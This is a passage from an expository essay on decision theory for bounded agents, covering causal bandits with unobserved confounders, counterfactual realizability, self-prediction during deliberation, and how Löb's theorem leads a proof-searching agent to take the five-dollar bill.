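Cutting the arrow into the action also discards information. The factors that incline the agent toward one option may affect how well each option turns out, but after the cut the agent can't use its inclination as evidence about them. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, constructed a case in which losing this information greatly reduces the agent's reward.

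A casino has two new slot machines. It has found that two things together predict which machine a player will choose: whether the player is drunk, and whether the machine is blinking. Players don't realise this. Sober players go to machine 1 when there is no blinking and to machine 2 when there is, and drunk players do the reverse. The casino fits the machines with sensors that detect drunkenness and sets the chances of winning as follows, where "habit" marks the machine that players choose if left alone:

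| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10% (habit) | 50% | 40% | 20% (habit) |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10% (habit) | 20% (habit) | 40% |

All four situations are equally common. Players who follow their habit win 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, so they win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, which inspectors check by paying random players to play a randomly chosen machine. Machine 1 then pays (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30%, and so does machine 2. The casino therefore passes the inspection even though it pays its ordinary customers half the legal minimum.

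Both machines pay out 15% of the time when people follow their habits and 30% of the time under randomisation, so neither set of results gives a player a reason to prefer one machine. An agent that compares P(Y|do(X=1)) with P(Y|do(X=2)) can do no better than choose at random.

But suppose a player notices that she is about to play machine 1. She must be either sober with no blinking or drunk with blinking, and in both situations machine 2 is better. By switching, she wins (50 + 40)/2 = 45% of the time. The same holds for a player who is about to play machine 2 and switches to machine 1. Bareinboim and colleagues propose that an agent should choose the act a that maximises

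E[Y_a | intended a′]

which is the average payout from doing a among the occasions on which the agent was inclined to do a′. In terms of the graph, they split the action in two. The hidden causes still influence the intention, and only the link from the intention to the final act gets cut.

The player's intention is evidence about the payouts because the same hidden factors determine both. If she knew whether she was drunk and the state of the lights, she could win at most 45% of the time, which is no better than she can do by using her intention. Knowing only the state of the lights would get her to 35%, and knowing only whether she was drunk would leave her at 30%. Her intention already combines the two facts, and she can use it without knowing what produced it. This suits an agent that cannot model its own decision-making but can observe the intention it produces.

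With two machines, the agent doesn't even need a record of anyone's intentions. Half of all players are inclined towards machine 1, and they win 15% of the time on it. If q is the chance that the other half would win on machine 1, the inspectors' average must satisfy

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q

so q = 0.45. Watching habitual players and running a randomised trial thus reveals, in combination, what neither reveals alone. With three machines, the corresponding equation has two unknowns, and the agent has to experiment separately on people with each intention. It can do this by interrupting a choice just before the player acts, noting which machine they were going for, and then randomising.

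Bareinboim and colleagues tested the rule in 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each. They measured regret, the shortfall in winnings compared with always playing the better machine. They compared their algorithm with Thompson sampling, a standard learning algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. Thompson sampling had an average regret of 150, equivalent to losing 15 percentage points on every play. A version that also used the player's intention as information had a regret of 11. Their own algorithm, which also started from data about habitual players, had a regret of 0.9.

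In a second simulated casino, habitual players won 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but when machines were assigned at random, players won slightly more often on machine 2 (37.5% against 35%). Here too, the best policy was to choose the machine the player was not inclined to choose. The three regrets were 84, 13 and 5.

### Is the intention just more information?

A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the casino paper, objected that if the agent can observe its intention, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, the standard name for a repeated choice in which the agent sees some relevant facts before each round. The authors agreed that treating the intention as such a fact solves the problem, and said this was the essence of their proposal. They claimed credit for distinguishing the intended action from the executed one, and for showing how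 to use data about habitual players.

The simulations largely support the reviewer, since just attending to the intention removed more than nine tenths of the regret in the first casino. The reviewer also asked why only the causal algorithm used the data about habitual players.

So although E[Y_a | intended a′] belongs to Pearl's third level in his notation, an agent can learn it by counting. It can take the rounds in which it was inclined towards machine 1 but played machine 2, and calculate the fraction it won. This fraction estimates an ordinary conditional probability, as long as the agent sometimes goes against its inclination for reasons unrelated to the payouts. The casino example shows that an agent can win less by averaging over its own inclinations, but it doesn't show that the agent needs retrospective counterfactuals.

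Another reviewer worried about cases where the intention is unrelated to the payouts. The agent then learns more slowly for no benefit, because it has four averages to estimate instead of two. The method also requires that the intention keep reflecting the hidden factors in the same way. If a gambler who profits from switching begins to feel drawn to the better machine first, switching will bring him back to 15%.

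### Which counterfactuals can an experiment measure?

Until recently, researchers generally assumed that no experiment could sample from third-level quantities. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), by Shpitser and Pearl, explains that no experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from them. The casino rule avoids this problem because each player plays only one machine. The experimenter can observe a player's intention to play machine 1 and their result on machine 2 in the same round.

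Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, turned this observation into a general test of whether an experiment can sample a quantity. They assume that any one case, such as a patient or a round of play, can go through each causal process at most once. Giving the patient an antidote and starting again doesn't count, because the first dose may have changed how the patient responds. To apply the test, we list everything that would have to happen to produce the quantity, and under what settings. An experimenter with enough control over the individual causal links can sample the quantity unless the same variable appears under two different settings, in which case no experiment can.

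The pair of results from both bills in the same round always fails this test, because the payment would have to occur twice. So no number of trials could distinguish the clerk who tosses one coin for both bills from the clerk who keeps a coin for each. Nobody can measure such quantities directly, but *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), which applies the test to decision problems, notes that they still have definite values in a causal model.

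The test also allows experiments that change a variable for only some of its effects. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine auditors who suspect that an automated speeding camera penalises red cars. Repainting a car might change how other drivers behave around it, and so how fast it goes. The auditors instead edit the car's colour in the video, which changes the software's input without affecting the traffic.

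Their example of a decision concerns someone who wants to limit her time on a social media platform. Each evening she uses either her computer or her phone, and she suspects that the platform exploits her habits. The chance that she stays within her limit depends on her strategy:

| Strategy | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 0.65 |
| Ignore her inclination and use either device | 0.70 |
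| Pick the best device given her inclination | 0.75 |
| Note her inclination, log in on a random device to see which advertisement appears, then pick the best device given both | 0.80 |

Raghavan and Bareinboim deny that the last strategy is merely a contextual bandit, in contrast to the reply to reviewers of the casino paper. When they gave a standard algorithm the inclination and the advertisement as extra facts, its regret was much higher, which they attribute to the algorithm ignoring how these facts are related. This suggests that an agent with several such clues needs a causal model to combine them well, though she still observes each clue before her final choice. They also prove that, for a broad class of bandit problems, no strategy based on finer counterfactuals does better, because most of the finer ones cannot be sampled. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan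 and Bareinboim, 2026) examines which further counterfactuals one can calculate once experiments of this kind have supplied some.

### Are a robot's choices interventions?

So far, an intervention has been a change that the agent makes in its model. Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, suggested that an intervention could also be an event in the world. On their view, evidential and causal decision theorists can both choose the option with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it, and they disagree only about what the option is. The evidential theorist takes it to be the act itself, while the causal theorist takes it to be a separate event that causes the act independently of the act's usual causes. In Newcomb's problem, an event that makes the agent take one box regardless of its disposition is no evidence that the million is there.

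Schwarz objects that there may be no outside event that sets the agent's act. The agent's disposition might completely determine what it does, and the predictor might make occasional mistakes only because she cannot read the disposition perfectly. A robot in this position still has a decision to make, and many people study decision theory because they want to program robots.

Adding an outside cause of the action doesn't necessarily help. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make it take one box. These fluctuations are independent of the agent's disposition, so they count as interventions in the technical sense. But its beliefs and desires have no effect on them, so an agent that asked what to expect given such a twitch would be evaluating an accident rather than a choice.

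Another difficulty, which Schwarz takes from the philosopher Reuben Stern, arises even when a suitable outside cause exists. An agent is sure that an intervention I has no influence on an outcome O, but it doesn't know how likely either of them is. It gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On H1, I and O each have a chance of 0.9, and on H2, each has a chance of 0.1. They are independent on both hypotheses, and the agent's overall credence in O is 0.5. If it learns that I has occurred, though, its credence in H1 rises to 0.9, and its credence in O becomes

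0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If O is good, an agent that conditions on its intervention I will choose I for the sake of O, even though the agent is certain that I does nothing to bring about O.

An interventionist's best reply is to return to Pearl's version, in which do(x) replaces a function in a model. Stern notes in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that one can understand P(y|do(x)) as the probability of y under a special kind of supposition, with no outside event to condition on. A robot can make this supposition about itself even if its program determines everything it does. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, revisits Glymour and Meek's proposal and extends it to agents with crystal balls or time machines. According to Stern, Hitchcock recommends causal models because they make us state which causal structure we are assuming and which question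 we are asking. That recommendation doesn't require choices to be uncaused.

This reply deals with the missing outside cause and the twitching muscles, but it leaves a puzzle that Schwarz raises in a later paper, *The Mystery of Agency*. Jack can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody thinks he should hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich. Schwarz observes that we evaluate options as if they were uncaused interventions, although we know that choices have causes. Part of the justification may be that Jack's bank balance is already settled, and cutting the arrow from his wealth to his act removes only the inference from the act back to his wealth. Fernandes gives the same reason for holding the past fixed when we use counterfactuals for control.

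In the earlier piece, Schwarz proposes keeping the causal models and dropping the interventions. The result is more or less the causal decision theory of Lewis and Skyrms. The agent treats causal models as hypotheses and averages the value of each ordinary act over them. It ignores the act's evidence about which hypothesis is true, and this removes Stern's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty, and this agent takes both boxes.

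This dispute matters much less for a limited agent than one might expect. If we apply Schwarz's rule to the supplement, with "careful" and "careless" as the two hypotheses, we get 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 for taking it and 0.60 for not taking it, as before. Neither this calculation nor the earlier one uses f_X, so the agent needs no model of its own decision, whether or not it thinks of its act as an intervention. But it has to know which background facts to hold fixed, because if it overlooks carefulness, it will mistake the correlation for an effect.

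Stern adds the condition that the agent must not already have evidence about what it will do. In his food-poisoning analogy, Fiona normally learns nothing about her dinner from finding out whether her lunch was contaminated. Once she has fallen ill, however, learning that the lunch was fine gives her more reason to suspect the dinner. Similarly, suppose a gene and an outside intervention can each cause someone to smoke. If they already know that they will smoke, the absence of an intervention is evidence for the gene, so conditioning on interventions no longer gives the causal theorist's answer.

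### Voltage, current and a sudden cloud

All of these calculations start from a list of variables, and an agent that cannot represent every particle has to choose the list. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, a forum post by John Wentworth, shows that the direction of causation can depend on what the model includes. When a supply maintains 1 volt across a 1,000-ohm resistor, a current of 1 milliamp flows, and an engineer will say that the voltage causes the current. When a supply instead maintains a current of 1 milliamp through the same resistor, the voltage across it is still 1 volt, but the engineer will say that the current causes the voltage.

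The two circuits behave identically until somebody changes something. If someone replaces the resistor with one of 2,000 ohms, the first circuit stays at 1 volt and its current falls to half a milliamp, while the second stays at 1 milliamp and its voltage rises to 2 volts. The direction of the arrow therefore depends on the supply and can't be determined from a model of the resistor alone.

Some interventions are also much better defined than others. In the first circuit, turning the supply down to half a volt has one obvious result. The result of setting the current to half a milliamp depends on how it is done, since turning down the supply leaves half a volt across the resistor, while swapping the resistor leaves 1 volt.

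According to Wentworth, a system supports natural classes of questions, which one can answer accurately from very little information. In these circuits, the resistance and the type of supply are enough to answer any question about voltage and current. Finding the mass of the components, or the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by three, would require entirely different information for each. An agent with little memory therefore has a strong reason to favour questions that belong to a natural class.

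One commenter on the post objected that engineers usually build a current supply from a voltage supply that keeps adjusting itself, so voltage causes current inside both circuits. Wentworth replied that turning a thermostat's knob causes the room to warm up, which is correct as a coarse description even though the heater and sensor affect each other in a loop. Another commenter proposed dropping the arrow between voltage and current, and instead describing the whole circuit, solving its equations, and treating any change as a change to the description. This works for a steady circuit, but it still relies on a coarse list of components. Wentworth conceded that counterfactuals belong to our models, but added that a model has to match the world to be useful, so we have much less freedom in choosing one than it might seem.

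*Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, a post by Martín Soto, identifies this matching as the main difficulty. Physics offers one well-defined kind of counterfactual, in which we replace one chunk of atoms with another and let the laws of physics run, but people usually mean something else. When we ask how yesterday's picnic would have gone in the rain, we mentally change "weather" from sunny to rainy and imagine the rest. If we made this change by replacing a block of clear air with a rain cloud, the picnickers would see a cloud appear from nowhere, and their alarm would spoil the picnic in a way we didn't intend.

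It is hard to say what would have happened if Mr Smith had won the election, because we could change the final count, the votes or the voters' minds, and each change alters something we wanted to hold fixed. Soto concludes that counterfactuals would be comparatively easy once we knew how our concepts correspond to physical states, because we could change the concept and look up which physical states fit the result.

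For an agent choosing between two bills, treating the action as an intervention is often good enough. The clerk pays according to which bill the agent takes and doesn't care why, so the agent can suppose that it takes the five without supplying a reason. This stops working when others respond to the agent's reasons. A clerk who knew that this customer always took the larger bill might see it take the five and wonder whether the ten was forged. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what leads the agent to act. The agent therefore has to decide whether "if I took one box" describes the same agent acting differently or an agent with a different disposition, and it can't determine which from the graph alone.

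## Can an agent weigh its options if it already knows what it will do?

Suppose the agent with the two bills is already certain it will take the ten but hasn't yet reached for it. Some philosophers think it is then no longer choosing. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn called it absurd to have probabilities for things one can bring about as one pleases, and Isaac Levi later summed up a similar view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

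Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes two versions of the thesis that deliberation crowds out self-prediction. The weak thesis is that an agent making a choice doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it doesn't give them any probability at all. Both apply only to the options the agent is choosing among now. Levi accepts that an agent can predict its own later choices just as it predicts other people's.

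### Dividing by zero

If the agent thinks it has a 1% chance of taking the five and trusts the clerk to pay, its probability of getting $5, given that it takes the five, is 0.01/0.01 = 1. A chance of one in a million gives the same answer. But once the agent is certain that it will take the ten, the ratio becomes 0/0. Any number x satisfies x × 0 = 0, so any answer is consistent with the agent's other beliefs. It could believe without contradiction that taking the five would bring a million dollars, or nothing.

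The weak thesis would prevent this, because every option would have a positive probability while the agent was still deciding, so the ratio would exist. The strong thesis wouldn't help, because without a probability for the act there is nothing to divide by. Rabinowicz suggests that the agent could still have conditional probabilities if we stop defining them as ratios and require only that they fit into some consistent set of probabilities. This avoids the division, but the agent then needs some other basis for its beliefs about the bill it won't take.

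Levi's own version of the weak thesis doesn't guarantee that each option has a positive probability either. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) requires only that each option be a "serious possibility", meaning that it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. Some serious possibilities have probability zero. For example, it is possible that the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses won't approach one half, but the probability of this is zero.

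A positive probability also doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, because taking the five may still be evidence of a fault. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it takes the five, and 90% of that chance comes from a fault that would also make it drop the money, taking the five seems to be worth only 50 cents.

### Betting on one's own act

Spohn and Levi both connect probabilities with bets. If someone thinks rain is 70% likely, a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains is 70 cents. The price divided by the prize is the betting rate, and it should be the same whether the prize is $1 or $100.

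Now suppose somebody offers the agent a bet that it will take the five. Taking the five instead of the ten costs the agent $5, so the bet is worth buying only if the prize exceeds the price by more than that:

| Price of the bet | Prize for taking the five | Betting rate | Best result with the bet | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $94 | $100 | 0.94 | $11 | $10 |
| $1 | $5 | 0.20 | $9 | $10 |

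The agent should buy the first bet and refuse the second. This would make no sense if the bets were about rain, because anyone willing to pay $94 for a chance of $100 should gladly pay $1 for the same chance of $5. But the agent controls whether it takes the five, so only the net gain from each bet matters. No betting rate separates the bets it should buy from those it should refuse, and Spohn concludes that an agent has no probability for an act it is choosing.

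Levi's argument uses a bet on the act that the agent prefers. For the two bills, it runs as follows:

1. The agent's probability for an act is its fair betting rate for that act.
2. If somebody offers the agent a bet that pays $100 for taking the ten, it can buy the bet, take the ten as it wanted to anyway, and collect. It should therefore be willing to pay any price up to $100, so its betting rate is 1.
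3. From 1 and 2, the agent is certain that it will take the ten.
4. An act that the agent is certain it won't perform is not one of its options.
5. From 3 and 4, the ten is its only option.
6. Rules of rational choice should sometimes exclude an option, but here there is nothing left for them to exclude.

The same reasoning applies whenever an agent prefers one act to the others. Levi finds no contradiction in this result, but he thinks it would be "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". To avoid it, he drops the assumption that a deliberating agent assigns its options probabilities that also serve as betting rates. He concedes that the agent could have probabilities of some other kind, but considers them useless because the agent couldn't use them to calculate expected values.

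### What is wrong with the argument?

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the first premise. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would expect to lie awake worrying about it. A bet that changes the probability of the event it is about is a poor measure of that probability, and bets on one's own acts are an extreme case of this.

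Rabinowicz questions the second premise. A driver behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if she might fail to change lanes. Similarly, an agent may be willing to buy the bet and take the ten, but unwilling to pay $100 for the bet if it has any doubt that it will then take the ten. Levi replies that "buy the bet and take the ten" is one of the options, and that an agent can't doubt that it would carry out the option it chose. This is fair, but it makes the bet part of the choice. The price the agent will pay then shows that it prefers the ten, not what probability it gave to taking it.

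Rabinowicz considers measuring the probability with a different bet, one that the agent would forget as soon as it had bought it, so that the prize couldn't influence what it did. This works for what the agent will do tomorrow, but not for a choice it makes at the same moment as the bet, because it has no time to forget.

Hájek also denies that a rational agent must be certain of choosing rationally. Even an agent that was certain of this might not yet know which choice was rational. Suppose someone comparing two mortgages is sure that they will take the cheaper one. Working out which one is cheaper may take them an hour, and until they finish they can assign a positive probability to taking each. Hájek quotes Robert Stalnaker's remark that an agent that saw every logical consequence of its beliefs would have no need to deliberate. This reply suits bounded agents especially well, because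 they need time to calculate. But once they finish the calculation, the reply no longer rules out certainty about what they will choose.

He objects that the fourth premise confuses what an agent can do with what it expects to do. You may be certain that you will order the red wine, yet still be able to order the white and want to check that red is better. This is true, but being able to take the five doesn't give the agent a value for 0/0.

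### Is the probability of an act ever useful?

Spohn has a second argument that doesn't involve bets. To choose, an agent has to know what each act would lead to and how much it would like the results. It doesn't need the probability of the act itself, so Spohn sees no reason to include that probability.

We can test this claim with a new version of the two bills. A predictor that the agent considers infallible has attached $20 to whichever bill it expects the agent to leave behind. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the ten. The $20 is then with the five with probability p, and a causal decision theorist calculates:

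- Value of taking the ten: 10 + 20(1 − p)
- Value of taking the five: 5 + 20p

At p = 0.5, the ten is worth $20 and the five $15, so the agent leans towards the ten. But when p reaches 0.8, the ten is worth only $14 and the five $21. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which the agent raises the probability of acts that look better than its current mix of inclinations, then recalculates. Here, it settles at p = 5/8, where each bill is worth $17.50. Hájek cites Skyrms's model as evidence that some theories of choice do need probabilities for acts. In this example, the agent couldn't calculate what either bill was worth without p, because it wouldn't know how likely the $20 was to be with each one.

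If the agent has no probability for its act, it can also lose its probabilities for other things. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq while believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife's worrying either.

Levi accepts a similar consequence for Newcomb's problem, and denies that it is a proper decision problem as philosophers usually state it. To see why, suppose the agent thinks that the predictor has a 90% chance of being right given either act, and also given either forecast. If a is the probability that the agent takes one box and b the probability that the predictor forecast one box, then

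a = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)

b = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

The only solution is a = b = 0.5. So an agent with these conditional probabilities is committed to a probability for its own act, even if it never assigned one directly. Rabinowicz, who gives the general equations, points out that evidential decision theory needs only the probabilities of outcomes given acts. An agent could therefore do without the probabilities of acts given forecasts, and Newcomb's problem would still be a decision problem.

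The philosopher James Joyce takes a position between the two sides. *Levi on causal decision theory* (Joyce 2002) defends an agent's right to form beliefs, while it deliberates, about what it will do. But Joyce also holds, in a passage quoted in *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019), that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to A, so I should A". The agent in the example with the extra $20 avoids this mistake, because it uses p as evidence of where the money is and doesn't treat its inclination towards a bill as a reason to take it.

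Beliefs about one's own acts also respond to evidence in an unusual way. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the act that an agent can create its own evidence for them. If an agent that has always taken the larger bill now resolves to take the smaller one, the resolution can be stronger evidence of what it will do than its whole past record.

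### Satnavs and toast

Hájek finds it odd that an agent's probability for an act should disappear when the agent starts to deliberate and return when it has finished. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. A satnav that is recalculating has no route to recommend. Miss Marple was 75% confident at lunchtime that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still reconsidering, so it would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident now. Liu and Price suggest that deliberation is the same kind of process, except that the agent is making up its mind about its own act.

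Whether an agent has this kind of gap depends on how it works. Liu and Price imagine a creature that decides whether to go left or right by tossing a coin inside its head. During the toss, it can assign each result a probability of one half. Another creature has to unplug its whole processor and toss that, so it can't expect anything until the processor is back in place. Humans may resemble the second creature if choosing takes up all their attention, but a bounded agent could have enough memory and processing power to resemble the first.

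Liu and Price also have an argument that doesn't depend on how fast or how well the agent works. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally look at the sky rather than into your own mind. The philosopher Richard Moran calls this feature of first-person thinking transparency, and thinks it applies to action too. If the owner of a guesthouse asks whether you will have toast this morning, you answer by deciding whether to have some. If she then asks whether you *expect* to order toast, you can only treat it as the same question. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly describes a decision as giving you a view of your future that rests on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely.

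On this account, an agent can know what it will do by deciding to do it, but while it is deciding, it can't treat its act as something to forecast from evidence. Liu and Price admit that this depends on what we mean by an agent. A phone in your pocket could predict your breakfast order while you were still thinking about it, and they exclude it from the agent only because it isn't responsible for your decision. Their earlier *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) similarly concedes that the thesis holds if we define credences by betting behaviour, but fails if we extend that definition slightly.

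The claim that a deliberating agent has no credence in its options is therefore too strong. It is true of some agents and on some definitions, but a bounded agent can store an estimate of what it will do and update it as it calculates. Katia Vavova, who replied to Hájek in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), takes the thesis to be that a deliberating agent shouldn't take predictions of its act into account. This is more plausible, but the example with the extra $20 shows that it is also too strong as a general ban, and *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds that the usual arguments don't support a blanket ban. Joyce's narrower claim, that the probability of an act is never in itself a reason to perform it, still holds.

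The ban on certainty still fits an agent that hasn't made up its mind. If it has no idea which bill is better and no other evidence about what it will do, it shouldn't be certain. But it could become certain before it finishes comparing its options, either because a reliable informant tells it what it will do or because it proves the answer from the text of its own program. It would then face 0/0.

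### Can the laws of nature tell an agent what it will do?

An agent could also learn what it will do from the laws of nature. Ismael, in *The Tension in Humeanism*, considers the rule that an agent should maximise expected utility given the laws and everything that has happened so far. Since Humean laws summarise all of history, including what the agent is about to do, an agent that knows them may already have information about its act. Ismael thinks it makes no sense to deliberate about whether to do something if you know you will. The Humean then has a problem, because anyone who knew the laws would have no use for their guidance.

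Ismael finds the solution in David Lewis's 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". Suppose that a law L, together with the past, implies that the agent will take the ten. As she presents Lewis's view, the agent is still able to take the five, and if it did, L would not be a law. From the agent's point of view, which laws hold depends partly on its decision. If its belief in L ever conflicted with its decision, it should give up the belief.

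In practice, this conflict doesn't arise. Ismael says that even if the laws are deterministic, we couldn't use them to predict that someone will take the long way home from work unless we knew the complete state, at some earlier time, of everything that could affect that person. Nobody has that much information. She therefore revises the rule so that the agent relies only on what it knows about the laws and the present state of the world. She adds that looking for laws is worthwhile only because the ones we find depend so little on what any of us does next. Coulomb's law, for example, doesn't seem to depend on which bill the agent takes.

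This works as long as the agent has some doubt about L. Suppose it is 99% confident that L is a law and certain about the relevant past. It can then assign a probability of at most 1% to taking the five. If that probability is positive, the agent can calculate what to expect given that it takes the five, but the probability of L given that act is zero, so it has to evaluate the act on the assumption that the laws are different. If the agent is certain of L, it can't do even this, because the ratio is 0/0 again.

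In this respect, L resembles the predictor in Newcomb's problem, since the agent's act is evidence about something the agent may not be able to influence. Fusco (2023) treats laws as predictors to defend causal decision theory against an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga. The comparison is less exact on Lewis's view, as Ismael presents it, because Humean laws depend partly on the agent's choice, unlike the contents of the opaque box.

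### A device that does the opposite

Demski and Garrabrant's agent that does the opposite of whatever forecast it hears has a mechanical counterpart. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a device with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will turn on, and it turns on the other one. We can compare it with two other devices, one that does whatever the prediction says and one that always turns on the red light:

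| Prediction fed in | Contrary device | Obedient device | Indifferent device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Red | Red |
| Green | Red | Green | Red |

Either prediction is correct for the obedient device, and only "red" is correct for the indifferent device. Neither is correct for the contrary device, even if the predictor has unlimited computing power and knows the deterministic laws and the complete state of the world at some past time. Dorst explains that such a predictor can exist alongside the contrary device as long as the predictor makes no prediction about the light, nobody feeds its prediction into the device, or the device malfunctions.

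A prediction can still be reliable if it is kept from the device. If we see someone feed in "red", we can write "green" on paper that the device never receives, and we will be right every time because the device follows a simple rule. The laws can therefore determine which light comes on, and an observer can know which one, although no one can tell the device the answer in advance and still be right.

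Dorst asks why the predictor has to fail. Ismael once proposed that a predictor inside the universe can never know everything that might affect the device. Dorst objects that the predictor could still guess the missing facts correctly. He prefers a Humean explanation, which Ismael had also put forward before she changed her mind. If the laws summarize what happens, the light the device turns on helps determine what the laws are, so the device guarantees that the predictor was wrong about them. This explanation requires that there be no facts yet about the future when the predictor makes its prediction. Dorst admits that this view of time seems to conflict with some of our best physics.

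There may be a simpler explanation. The predictor is part of the world whose future it is calculating. To calculate which light will come on, it needs to know which prediction will go into the device, but that prediction is the result of the same calculation. Dorst himself notes the similarity to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof uses a program that obtains a prediction of its own behavior and then does the opposite. Likewise, the predictor could have the right laws and starting state and still fail to complete a correct calculation. This explanation applies whether laws are summaries or something more.

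An agent can also be contrary towards its own predictions. Suppose it writes down which bill it expects to take and then always takes the other one. It can never write down a correct prediction, but someone who reads what it wrote can. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that we can't always predict what a free agent will do, even if we have full information about the agent and its situation and it doesn't choose at random. For the contrary agent, this is true only of predictions that it sees before it acts.

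Contrariness would keep the agent from being both certain and right about its act, but it would also force the agent to take the five whenever it writes "ten". An ordinary agent that wants more money is closer to the indifferent device. Someone can tell it that it will take the ten, and it will still take the ten. If it fully believes them, it assigns probability zero to taking the five while both bills are still in front of it.

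## What goes wrong when an agent deduces the results of its actions from its own program?

An agent that can prove theorems about its own program may be able to prove both what it will do and what each act leads to. Some agents that reason this way still choose badly, taking the five-dollar bill without making any logical mistake.

Reasoning from programs is useful because an agent can work out the results of its actions without being told which part of the world is predicting it. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a forum post from 2011, Vladimir Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a short program that runs the agent's program once to fill the boxes and again to calculate the reward. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the rule of following the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything.) An agent that reads this program can prove that both runs give the same answer,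 and therefore that taking one box brings $1,000,000.

### Two short programs

Demski and Garrabrant write the choice between the two bills as a pair of programs, U for the universe and A for the agent:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    for a limited time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
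    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

Each program can refer to its own text and to the other's. The arrow is the material conditional. We would expect the agent to prove that taking the five yields $5 (x) and taking the ten yields $10 (y). Since x is smaller than y, it would keep searching, find no proof in which x is larger, and return 10 when its time ran out.

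The trouble comes from a different sentence, P: "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". The second half looks false, since no line of U returns 0.

### Löb's theorem

The agent reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express claims about what a program returns and about what Peano arithmetic itself proves. Logicians write □P for "P is provable".

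In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P:

□(□P → P) → □P

This is surprising because "if we can prove it, it's true" sounds harmless to say about any statement. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, as an example. If Peano arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. So a system that proves only truths can prove such a sentence only about statements it can already prove.

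The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". Logicians have a general method for constructing sentences like this. We assume that the system can prove □P → P, and argue inside the system:

1. Suppose ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to ψ.
2. If ψ is provable, the system can also prove that ψ is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
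3. From 1 and 2, if ψ is provable, then P is provable.
4. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if ψ is provable, then P is true.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to ψ, so we have now proved ψ.
6. Since ψ is provable, line 4 gives us P.

### Why the agent takes the five

We now apply the theorem to the two programs, assuming for the moment that the agent's search is long enough to find any proof we need.

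1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof of P, or of another sentence with x > y, and returns 5.
2. Since A() = 5, the universe returns 5. So "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" is true.
3. Since A() = 5, it is false that A() = 10. A material conditional with a false "if" part is true, so "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is true.
4. From 2 and 3, P is true. So if P is provable, P is true.
5. Lines 1 to 4 rely only on the text of the two programs, so the agent's formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
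6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof with x > y and takes the five.

The material conditional with a false "if" part enters in line 3. Nothing before that line connects taking the ten with a payment of zero. "If A() = 10, then U() = 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent then uses this conditional as its reason for not taking it.

### Why experience doesn't help

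Whether the sentence about the ten is true depends on what the agent does:

| Sentence | If the agent takes the five | If the agent takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| A() = 5 → U() = 5 | True | True |
| A() = 10 → U() = 10 | True | True |
| A() = 10 → U() = 0 | True | False |

An agent that takes the five can prove all three sentences. The last two don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that A() is not 10, which is correct. So the agent has no false belief that more evidence could remove. If it plays again tomorrow, it will take the five again, expecting $5 and receiving $5. Only taking the ten would make the third sentence false, and the agent won't take the ten because it has proved that sentence.

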